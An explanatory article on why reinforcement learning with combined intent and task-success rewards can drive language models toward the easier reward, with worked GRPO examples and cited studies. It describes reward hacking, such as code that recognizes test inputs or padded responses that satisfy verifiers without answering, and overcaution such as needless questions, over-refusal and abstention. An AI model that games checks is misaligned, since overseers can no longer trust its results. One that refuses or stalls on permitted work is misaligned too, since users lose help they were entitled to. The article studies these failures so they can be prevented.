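# When a language model earns the easier of two rewards: intent, task success and lopsided training

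## Rewarding a model for intent and for success

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Companies that build large language models first train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as mathematics and coding.

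The reward is a number, and a learner can often raise it without doing what its designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could earn that reward by hiding things under the tables.

The robot has one badly chosen reward, but language models often train on two or more at once, and trouble can arise even if each is sensible on its own. Suppose one reward is for respecting what the user asked and the other is for getting the task done. If one is much easier to earn, training can produce a model that earns it and neglects the other. A model that neglects the task may refuse, hedge, ask needless questions, or meet a word count without answering, while one that neglects the user's intent may pass the grader but ignore instructions. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that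 when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often maximizes that one, whatever weights the designers assign.

Few published experiments combine an explicit reward for intent with a reward for success. Most of the evidence comes from closely related experiments that combine a reward for a good answer with one for format, length, safety or admitting ignorance.

### From a prompt to an update

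During training, the policy writes several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. For a chatbot, a rollout is a single reply, while for an agent that can run programs or search the web, it is the whole sequence of actions, including any questions to the user. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm compares these rewards and changes the model's parameters slightly to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less, then moves on to the next prompts.

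Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal of this kind of training as

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

where τ is a rollout, p(τ) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives it, R(τ) is its reward, and the sum runs over all possible rollouts. In words, J is the average reward that the policy earns. The designers choose R. Training can only move p, which means shifting probability from some responses to others, and a brilliant response that the policy never samples never gets a score.

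### The two terms and their scorers

Suppose a user writes, "Fix the date converter so that it handles leap years, and don't add any outside libraries." One part of the reward, the success term, scores whether the model accomplished the task. In this case, tests check whether the converter works. Another part, the intent term, scores whether the model respected what the user asked for, including stated limits such as the one on outside libraries.

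A composite reward is a training reward that combines two or more separately scored terms, most simply by adding them. A conditional reward counts one term only when another has reached a set level. For example, a model might get no credit for avoiding libraries unless its code passes the tests. *LANG* (2026), a paper on reasoning in many languages, rewards a response only if its language, format and answer are all correct.

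The scores can come from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks a response and returns a score, usually 0 or 1. Software tests are verifiers, and so are the short Python functions that *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses to check whether a response meets an output constraint, which is a condition set in the prompt, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Where no program can do the checking, designers may use a reward model, which is trained on preference data to score responses. To produce this data, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give that one the higher score.

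A judging model is an existing language model that grades responses against written criteria without being specially trained to do so. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses one to grade an agent's clarifying questions. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human user, usually with information that the agent lacks. In *IntentRL* (2026), the simulated user has a list of hidden wishes, and part of the agent's reward depends on how close its question is in meaning to one of those wishes.

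The division between intent and success depends partly on how the rewards are defined. *SENTINEL* (2026) trains tool-using agents on a single task reward, which checks whether the final interaction satisfies both the user's request and the constraints of the environment, so its success reward already includes some of the intent.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, reward task success and intent separately. Their agents work on software and web-research tasks and can ask a simulated user questions. The success term scores the outcome of the task. The intent term has two parts. The first adds 0.05 if all the questions were easy for the user to answer, and subtracts 0.1 for each question that made the user think needlessly and 0.5 for each that would have required the user to do extra work. The second adds 0.05 if the agent fully complied with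 the user's stated preferences about the interaction, and subtracts for violations.

Designers want both intent and success because neither guarantees the other. Sun and colleagues also trained an agent on the success term alone. On a task that required finding the functions a bug report concerns, its success score rose from 38.59 to 56.77 out of 100, while its score for following preferences fell from 69.07 to 57.43. The agent trained on the full composite reward scored almost as high on success, at 56.26, and reached 89.26 on preferences. So in this case an agent could improve at the task without getting worse at following preferences.

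Attention to intent can also improve task success. Users leave things out, and agents that could not ask questions scored 44.11 on deliberately vague versions of the bug reports, against 64.50 on precise ones. *SpeakRL* rewarded only the quality of clarifying questions, not task success, yet the success rate on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations rose from 25.63% to 46.17%.

### What makes a term cheap

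The cheap term is the one that the current policy can raise with the least change in behavior and the least risk of failure.

How easily training can raise a reward term depends heavily on how often the policy already earns it. If a policy follows the user's preferences in two rollouts out of three but solves the task in only one out of fifty, the algorithm has far more examples of following preferences to reinforce. If every rollout already earns a term, there is nothing left to raise. The starting model that Sun and colleagues used, Seed-OSS-36B, scored 69.07 on preferences and 38.59 on success in the bug-location task. GPT-5, which they tested without further training, scored 12.96 on preferences and 55.83 on success. These scores are not strictly comparable, since the success score gives partial credit and the preference score counts only sessions in which the agent asked something. By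 this measure, though, following preferences would be the easier term for Seed-OSS-36B, and finding the functions would be the easier term for GPT-5.

The second property is effort. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and it can be very short. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the first token of each response is a choice between answering and refusing, and a refusal ends the response immediately. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, allow their agents up to 32,000 tokens of output to find the functions that cause a bug. Learning to produce one correct token is much easier than learning to carry out a long search in which any step can go wrong.

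The third property is safety from failure. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed positive reward to any response that ends in abstention, so that reward is certain, whereas an attempted answer may be wrong. Penalties can have a similar effect. *IACM-RL* (2026) gives an agent a reward of −1 for calling a tool when it should have asked the user for clarification. This penalty is reasonable, but it makes calling a tool riskier than asking whenever the agent can't tell whether clarification is needed.

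Either reward can be the easier one to earn, even for the same task. Pyatkin and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears more than once. A chat model can easily write a recipe but will struggle to meet the constraint, so the success reward is easy to earn and the intent reward is hard. They report that many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained with verifiers for output constraints tend to prioritize the constraint. If the user had instead asked for the word "mascarpone" to appear three times, the intent reward would have been very easy to earn.

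### Two directions of failure, and a test

A lopsided policy scores high on one term by giving up the other, when a response good on both was possible.

In the date converter example, the model might ask "Which calendar should I use?" and stop, even though the code plainly uses only one. It hasn't added a library or gone against the user's wishes, so a careless intent scorer will give it a full score, but the converter still breaks every leap-year February. Refusing to touch the code would have much the same result. If the model instead installs an outside date library, every test passes and it earns the full success reward, even though the user asked it not to add one.

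The condition at the end of the definition matters because a question, a refusal or an "I don't know" is sometimes what the user needs. If the code really mixes two calendars and nothing settles which one the user wants, the question is the right response. Likewise, over-refusal means refusing requests the model could have answered safely, so turning down a dangerous request doesn't count.

Training is lopsided if the policy scores poorly on one reward term when it could have scored well on both. The low score is easy to see by looking at each term separately and not just at their sum. It is harder to show that a better response was available.

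One way is to remove the constraint and compare the answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request by itself, and judging models rated the answer 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also demanded exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which satisfies the verifier but scored 2.00 for quality. A model that can write the explanation should easily be able to write one with exactly five numbers. A single response like this doesn't establish that the whole policy is lopsided, which would take many prompts. The tiramisu recipe is a harder case because there may be no good recipe that uses every word only once. If there isn't, the model has to either sacrifice quality or break the constraint.

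Comparing prompts that leave something out with prompts that don't can show whether a model asks questions only when it needs to. After training with the full composite reward, Sun and colleagues' agents asked at least one question on every vague bug-location prompt, up from half of them, and still rarely asked on precise prompts. A policy that had only learned to ask questions out of habit would have asked them on the precise prompts too.

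When a model abstains, a correct answer counts as "available" only if that particular policy can produce it. A hard mathematics problem has a correct answer, but a small model that can't find it gives nothing up by declining to guess. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore forces the model to answer each prompt repeatedly and keeps only the prompts on which a conservative estimate of its accuracy clears a set threshold. If the model later refuses those prompts, inability is unlikely to be the reason.

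### GRPO with four rollouts

Many of the relevant experiments use one algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It rests on the idea of an advantage: how much better a rollout scored than a baseline. The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), typically trains a second model about as large as the policy to estimate the baseline. GRPO avoids that expense by sampling a group of rollouts for the same prompt and using their average reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

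advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here is a group of four for the date converter, with one point for each term:

| Rollout | Intent | Success | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the converter without a library | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Asks a needless question and stops | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Installs a library; tests pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Installs a library; tests fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

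The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the first rollout gets (2 − 1) / 0.71, or about 1.41. GRPO applies that number to every token of the rollout, which makes the whole response more likely. The last rollout gets about −1.41 and becomes less likely. The middle two get 0, so GRPO pushes neither up nor down. One earned only the intent reward and the other only the success reward, but this difference is lost when the rewards are added. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to preserve it by scoring each objective separately within the group.

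That group contained a rollout that was good on both terms. Suppose instead that the policy can't yet fix the converter, and the group consists of two needless questions and two failed attempts that installed a library. The totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the needless questions, although no rollout fixed the converter. If all four rollouts had asked the question, every advantage would be zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, a group whose rollouts mostly get the same score adds little to the update, however many of them were wrong.

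GRPO usually includes two restraints, clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value when the policy generated the rollouts. The KL penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to penalize moving away from the starting model's response probabilities. If the starting model usually answers questions, the penalty discourages training from turning it into one that never does. The penalty's strength depends on a coefficient, which varies widely: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, and zero in *LANG*, which describes leaving the penalty out as common practice. *Knowing When to Quit* keeps a penalty but computes it only over tokens other than the abstention token, because the starting model gives that token zero probability. Abstaining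 therefore incurs no direct KL penalty.

Training can still favor behavior that incurs a penalty if the reward for it is large enough. Constrained optimization instead maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a set bound. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a forerunner of PPO, did this with an explicit bound on KL divergence, as Shen and colleagues recount. A designer could in principle do the same with intent, maximizing task success while requiring an average intent score of at least 0.9. This kind of constraint applies to the policy during training, and the user never sees it, whereas an output constraint is part of the user's prompt and applies to one response. Pyatkin and colleagues train on prompts with up to six output constraints each, but their reward is a weighted sum of verifier scores with no required minimum for any of them.

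## Why training moves toward the cheaper reward

A policy can become lopsided for two reasons. The lopsided policy may earn the highest average reward, in which case the training worked but the designers chose the wrong reward and have to change it. Or another policy may earn more, but training settles on the lopsided one before finding it. In that case, designers may do better with easier practice tasks, more rollouts per prompt or a stronger starting model.

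### When the lopsided policy earns the most

In an invented example based on the date converter, the model can do one of three things. It can ask a needless question and stop. It can make an honest attempt at the fix, which works with probability p. Or it can game the grader by writing code that recognizes the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers.

| Behavior | Intent | Success | Total with equal weights |
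|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a needless question and stop | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Attempt the fix honestly | 0.7 | p | 0.7 + p |
| Game the grader | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

As before, the needless question gets full marks for intent, but the honest attempt gets only 0.7 because the model sometimes breaks one of the user's limits.

With equal weights, the attempt earns more reward than the question if p exceeds 0.3, but more than gaming the grader only if p exceeds 0.4. At p = 0.35, the policy that earns the most reward therefore games the grader every time, and a perfect training algorithm would find it.

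The obvious response is to change the weights. Let k be the weight on intent divided by the weight on success. The three totals are then k, 0.7k + p and 0.2k + 0.9. The attempt beats the question if

k < p / 0.3

and it beats gaming if

k > (0.9 − p) / 0.5

Some value of k satisfies both conditions only if (0.9 − p) / 0.5 is less than p / 0.3. This simplifies to 0.27 < 0.8p, or p > 0.3375. So if p is below about 0.34, no choice of weights makes the honest attempt the best option. Above that, the range of weights that work is narrow at first and then widens:

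| Chance that an honest attempt works | Values of k for which it is the best option |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | none |
| 0.35 | 1.10 to 1.17 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 to 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 to 2.67 |

At p = 0.2, gaming earns the most reward when k is below 1.125, and asking the needless question earns the most when k is above it. A designer who notices the gaming and keeps raising the weight on intent will eventually get a model that asks needless questions, without passing through a setting where the model tries to fix the converter.

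Repairing the intent scorer can make the honest attempt earn the most reward where reweighting can't. If the scorer gave a needless question 0.5 instead of 1.0, the honest attempt would earn more than the question under any positive weights. At p = 0.2, it would also earn more than gaming once k exceeded 1.4.

### The geometry of weighted sums

A graph with intent on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical shows why weights can fail. Each behavior is a point, and all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the total means moving that line outward until it touches the last available point. The needless question is at (1.0, 0) and gaming is at (0.2, 0.9), so a straight line between them has a height of 0.3375 where intent is 0.7. If the honest attempt is below that height, one of the other two behaviors will have a higher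 total whatever the weights.

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the attainable outcomes. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing tasks for drones, proves the general result that a point on the front that lies inside the hull, away from its edge, does not maximize any weighted sum of the objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the same problem for language models.

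Experiments also show that a weighted total of rewards can miss good trade-offs. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In a version where the front (the set of best possible trade-offs) has a dent, 11 settings of the weights still missed solutions in the dent. An algorithm that tracks the whole front instead of a weighted total found most of them.

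*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports a proof that any Pareto-optimal point can be recovered with some choice of weights, provided the policies are stationary, meaning that they use the same action probabilities whenever a situation recurs. This is because such policies can randomize, which fills in the dents. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a weighted sum then has an optimum at one of the front's corners, and every other point on the front is a mixture of corners.

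In the invented example, a policy could ask the needless question 62.5% of the time and game the grader the other 37.5%. It would average 0.7 on intent and 0.3375 on success. If honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, this mixture matches them on intent and beats them on success, so the honest attempt is not on the Pareto front of average scores.

The training objective is an average over rollouts. Under a weighted sum, a point for intent in one rollout and a point for success in another count the same as both points in a single rollout. But each user sees only one response, so some get a pointless question and the others get rigged code. Designers who want both intent and success in the same response need another way to combine the terms.

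### What happens as skill rises

The calculation so far holds p fixed, but training is meant to raise it. If honest attempts improve from p = 0.2 to p = 0.6, their equal-weight total rises from 0.9 to 1.3. Gaming totals 1.1, so the reward that initially favored it would now favor the honest fix.

A model gets better at fixing converters mostly by trying to fix them. At p = 0.2, trying has the lowest total of the three options, so training makes it less likely and the model gets less of the practice that would have raised p. Whether gaming is the optimum therefore depends on whether we count the skill the model could have acquired. If p could never have risen above 0.4, the reward was at fault, but if it could have reached 0.6, training got stuck before the model became skilled enough to earn more by trying.

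A more capable model may also get better at gaming, so rising skill doesn't always favor honesty. If gaming succeeded every time, it would earn a total of 1.2, and the honest attempt would need p above 0.5 to earn more.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Designers often add a helper reward to guide a learner toward a distant goal, and the learner can end up pursuing that reward instead of the goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case, an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. The agent learned to balance purely from a penalty for falling over, which took about 500 falls, according to Randløv's Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998).

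When training an agent to ride to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded it for driving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because each circle earned a reward on the stretch toward the goal and no penalty on the way back.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example of the problem. An agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now nets 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. With no limit on the number of trips, this eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

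The cure is to charge 3 points for each step back. A round trip then loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added the bonus. The slides present a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that generalizes this. Attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and let the helper reward for moving from s to s′ be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

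where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Any policy that is optimal with this helper is also optimal without it. When γ is 1, the bonuses around any closed loop cancel out, so there is nothing to gain by going in circles.

The theorem is useful for progress bonuses, such as partial credit for locating the function that contains a bug. It is less useful for an intent term, because potential-based rewards are designed to leave the best policy unchanged. A reward for respecting a ban on outside libraries must be able to change the best policy, since a user who forbids them wants a different result from one who allows them.

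### Workers who shift their effort

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure.

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort t to put into each of several tasks, at a personal cost C(t). The employer benefits from all the tasks but sees only noisy measurements of performance, and pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus at rate α for measured performance. With a single measurement, the value of the job to the worker is

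αμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

Here μ(t) is the performance the employer expects to measure, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The last term is the cost to the worker of an uncertain income. The employer sets α knowing that the worker will then choose the efforts that maximize this value.

One of their applications is a contractor remodeling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail or courtesy, and the job is worthless if it has none of these unmeasured qualities. The contractor finds an hour of effort equally burdensome on any part of the job. If the owner pays any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all effort into speed. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

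The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly for effort. In the teaching example, the best bonus for basic skills is proportional to B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly teaching higher-order thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The more the two compete, the smaller the bonus should be. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. For a language model, this suggests lowering the easier reward when there is no good way to raise the other.

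The analogy fails in several places, however. A language model doesn't find effort unpleasant, and standard training maximizes average reward regardless of how much the reward varies. Its behaviors compete for probability, since making one response more likely makes others less likely. A fixed wage wouldn't work either. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, but a model that earns the same reward for every rollout learns nothing.

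Their problem is also one of measurement, whereas designers of language model training can score both intent and success, and one can still be much harder for the model to earn. The worker in the contract model already knows how to do every task and immediately chooses the best response to the contract. The contract model can explain why a lopsided policy might be optimal, but it has no learning process that could get stuck.

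### How training gets stuck

Whether training gets stuck depends first on how much a reward varies. If a policy earns a 0/1 reward with probability p, the reward's variance is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 13 times smaller, 0.0196, when p is 2%.

Variance matters because the algorithm learns by comparing good rollouts with bad ones. In the simplest case, a single parameter θ sets the chance of earning the reward along an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The slope of the average reward as θ changes is then p(1 − p). A reward that the policy earns half the time therefore climbs about 13 times as steeply as one that it earns 2% of the time, even if both are worth the same number of points. This applies to more realistic models too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that the surface training climbs is almost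 flat when reward variance is low.

In GRPO, a term provides no signal when every rollout in a group scores the same on it. For groups of eight independent rollouts, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

| How often the policy earns the term | Groups of eight with no signal from it |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 97% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 66% |

Suppose the policy succeeds at the task 2% of the time and satisfies the intent term half the time. With eight rollouts per prompt, 85% of groups contain no success, so any update from those groups comes entirely from differences in intent reward. In fewer than 1% of groups do all rollouts receive the same intent reward. Larger groups help but require more compute, and even with 64 rollouts per prompt, 27% of groups would still contain no success.

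GRPO partly compensates by dividing each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its success score is 0.875 above the average and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so its advantage is about 2.65. In a group with four successes, each would get an advantage of 1. The division enlarges the advantage of rare successes, but it has no effect on a group that contains none. It reduces the ratio of the slopes from about 13 to about 9 for the one-parameter policy with groups of eight.

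Adding the rewards before dividing weakens the effect. In a group with one correct fix worth 2 points, four needless questions worth 1 point each and three failures worth 0, the fix gets an advantage of 1.89 instead of 2.65. Each needless question gets 0.38, so the update reinforces the questions even though another rollout solved the task.

The table also suggests that training might eventually shift toward the harder term. Once the policy earns the intent term 95% of the time, two in three groups provide no signal from that term. For example, a reward for short answers may rise early in training and then leave little more to gain. Whether task success catches up depends on whether the policy still attempts the task.

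If the model attempts the task in half its rollouts and 4% of attempts work, the overall success rate is 2%. If early training then replaces most attempts with needless questions, so that only a tenth of rollouts are attempts, the success rate falls to 0.4% and 97% of groups contain no success. The model is as good at the task as before, but it rarely produces successes it could learn from. A policy that has learned to say "I don't know" can lose its chances to learn in the same way.

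### Why the best response can lose ground

Shang and colleagues show mathematically how a mediocre response can draw probability away from the best one. In their simplified setting, the model gives each response a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes each raw score at a rate equal to

probability × advantage

where the advantage is the reward minus the policy's average reward.

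In the date converter example, again with invented numbers, the needless question has a probability of 50% and earns 1 point, the correct fix has a probability of 2% and earns 2 points, and every other response earns nothing. The average reward is 0.54. The fix has the larger advantage, 1.46 against 0.46, but multiplying each advantage by the response's probability gives a push of 0.23 for the question and only 0.029 for the fix, so the question's raw score rises about eight times as fast. If the failures are spread thinly over many different responses, the fix becomes less likely at first, even though it is the best response.

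Shang and colleagues prove that if the best response starts out rare enough, the policy can take arbitrarily long to learn it. The policy first puts almost all its probability on a mediocre response, which leaves hardly any variation to learn from. In one of their simulations, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy moved to the mediocre response and stalled. When they cut the mediocre reward to −1, the policy went directly to the best response, even though the new reward was less accurate.

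The delay isn't necessarily permanent, but if training ends during it, the model is still lopsided. The proof covers only a single prompt, exact calculations instead of sampled rollouts, and responses with no features in common. Shang and colleagues find that when responses do share features, a mediocre response need not hinder progress toward the best one. When their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best response. By this reasoning, a nearly correct fix could be a useful step toward a correct one, while a habit of asking and stopping probably wouldn't be.

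They also trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. Each dataset paired ordinary requests with two output constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. Both rewards were for meeting constraints, so the experiment is only an analogue of rewarding intent and task success. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both versions tended to teach both constraints.

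In some cases with a large initial gap, however, the model quickly learned both constraints from half points and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. So the initial success rate isn't the only thing that makes a term easy to learn. Still, agents other than language models can also struggle to learn a rare reward alongside a common one. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that balance several objectives, reports that agents can fall short on objectives with sparse rewards when they train on others at the same time.

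### When the model never succeeds

In the extreme case, the model never succeeds at the task. If success is the only reward, the model doesn't change. If intent is also rewarded, the model changes, but only toward intent, so the total reward may rise steadily while the model learns nothing about the task.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the case with only one reward. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a description of a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the center to one tip. The model never found the path, and ordinary training left its success rate at zero. They then tried methods that reward intermediate steps, identify more precisely which steps helped, or encourage varied responses. These failed too, although every method worked on a smaller network that the model could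 already solve about 20% of the time.

One of the methods judges a step by whether it changes the chance of eventually succeeding. If every continuation fails both before and after the step, the estimated change is zero, and the reward that was meant to be richer provides no more signal than the original. This explains some of the failures. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried judging steps with a second model that could solve the task. That produced signals for at least half the steps, but the model being trained often degenerated into repeating characters. They suspect the two models were too different for one to guide the other.

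Adding easier tasks did work. When half the training examples came from networks with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the large networks, with no change to the algorithm or the reward.

The choice of easy tasks mattered. With networks of two long branches, the model learned to explore just two branches before answering, which is too few when there are ten. With five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly and never backtrack. In both cases the average reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model had learned the easy half of the training set and nothing that helped with the other half.

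## Meeting the stated constraints without answering the request

One common way to train models to follow instructions is to add output constraints, such as "use at least 300 words", to ordinary requests and reward responses that pass verifiers for those constraints. Nothing checks whether a response answers the request, so one that meets the constraints but ignores the request gets the same reward as one that also answers it fully.

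A reward from verifiers alone has an intent term but no success term. Only the starting model's existing behavior and the KL penalty, if there is one, keep the answers useful. This makes it an extreme analogue of a reward with one easy term and one hard one. Experiments that add a score for the answer are a closer match.

Models have learned to satisfy an instruction's surface constraints while ignoring its purpose. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) credits the developers of Tülu 3, an openly released family of language models, with first studying this problem in 2024. The developers dealt with it by stopping training when general abilities began to decline, which limits the damage but does not change the reward.

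### A flower shop and 972 words

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of what this training can produce. A shop sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every yuan off the price sells 25 more pots. The task is to find the price cut that would earn the most. The response must also have at least 972 words, use the word "interview" at least five times, include four keywords, among them "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The model repeated the required words in bold and did no calculation.

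The constraints are silly, but they don't prevent an answer. The best cut is 19.6 yuan, which gives a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model could have worked that out in a few sentences and padded the rest.

Pyatkin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses directly. They tested it on two sets of constraints. IFEval, an older test, has 25 kinds of constraint, all of which appeared in the training. IFBench, which they built, has 300 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint that did not appear in the training. They also used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judging model rates answers to general requests.

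| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with verifiers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with verifiers and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with verifiers alone raised the model's score by 19.1 points on IFBench, which tests kinds of constraint it hadn't been trained on, so it had learned something general about meeting constraints. But its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12.2 points. Requests in that test have no appended constraints, so the behavior it learned also hurt its answers when there was no constraint to meet. The model hadn't become less capable overall, since its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell only from 84.3 to 83.2.

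### Adding a score for the answer

The last row of the table comes from a composite reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model to score how good each response was, and combined that score S with the verifier score V:

- F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- F = V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score over a large set of instructions.

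The composite run kept most of the AlpacaEval 2 score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Some of the difference may come from other settings. The composite run used eight rollouts per prompt instead of 16 and was scored after 1,100 steps, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues describe 2,000 steps as a typical day's run.

The formula also has a weakness, which is easiest to see on a prompt with one constraint worth one point:

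| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Good answer that meets the constraint | 2 |
| Poor answer that meets the constraint | 0.5 |
| Good answer that breaks the constraint | 0 |
| Poor answer that breaks the constraint | 0 |

A poor answer that meets the constraint still earns a higher reward than a good one that breaks it. Suppose a group of eight contains four of each, with rewards of 0.5 for the poor answers and 0 for the good ones. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so GRPO gives the poor answers an advantage of +1 and the good ones −1, just as it would with the verifier alone. The half-point penalty has no effect in this group because it halves both the gap between the rewards and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

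The formula helps once the policy finds a response that both answers the request well and meets the constraint. If such a response replaces one of the four poor answers, it gets an advantage of 2.46. The three remaining poor answers get only 0.10, and the four good answers that break the constraint get −0.69.

With several constraints, a reward for following instructions can favor a response that breaks most of them over one that meets them all. If three constraints share one point equally, a good answer that meets only one earns 1.33, while a poor answer that meets all three earns 0.5.

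### Requiring both checks to pass

Guo and colleagues remove the half-point for poor answers. A response earns 1 if it passes both the verification and a separate intent check, and 0 otherwise. In the intent check, a judging model infers the purpose of the instruction and decides whether the response fulfils it. Despite its name, this check is closer to a success term, because it scores the answer rather than its compliance with the stated constraints.

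The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so an all-or-nothing reward needs prompts of the right difficulty. Guo and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each prompt eight times. They kept prompts that it passed at least once but no more than half the time, and added constraints to those it passed more often to make them harder. After five rounds they had 7,324 suitable prompts and had set aside 10,772 that the model never passed. When they skipped this filter, the 7-billion-parameter model they trained scored 79.11% on IFEval instead of 83.73%.

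The study measures cheating with trap prompts. One asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and shows the format with the word "title" as a placeholder. A model that copies the placeholder and its brackets passes a program that checks only for brackets. Other traps detect lists of dummy entries, section markers with nothing under them, and a single letter repeated to reach a required count. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the response matches at least one of these known patterns. The traps are not part of the reward, because a model penalized for these patterns might learn to avoid only them.

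Guo and colleagues report that the intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a separate run with simple scripts as the only reward, the rate peaked at 65.74%. Models trained with a KL penalty but without the intent check still had high hack rates.

The traps also show that a constraint score can be misleading. One model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 83.73% for the model trained with it, but it also had a high hack rate, so anyone looking only at IFEval would have chosen the wrong model. The intent check didn't reduce general ability. The 7-billion-parameter model's average across 12 general tests went from 66.95 to 67.18.

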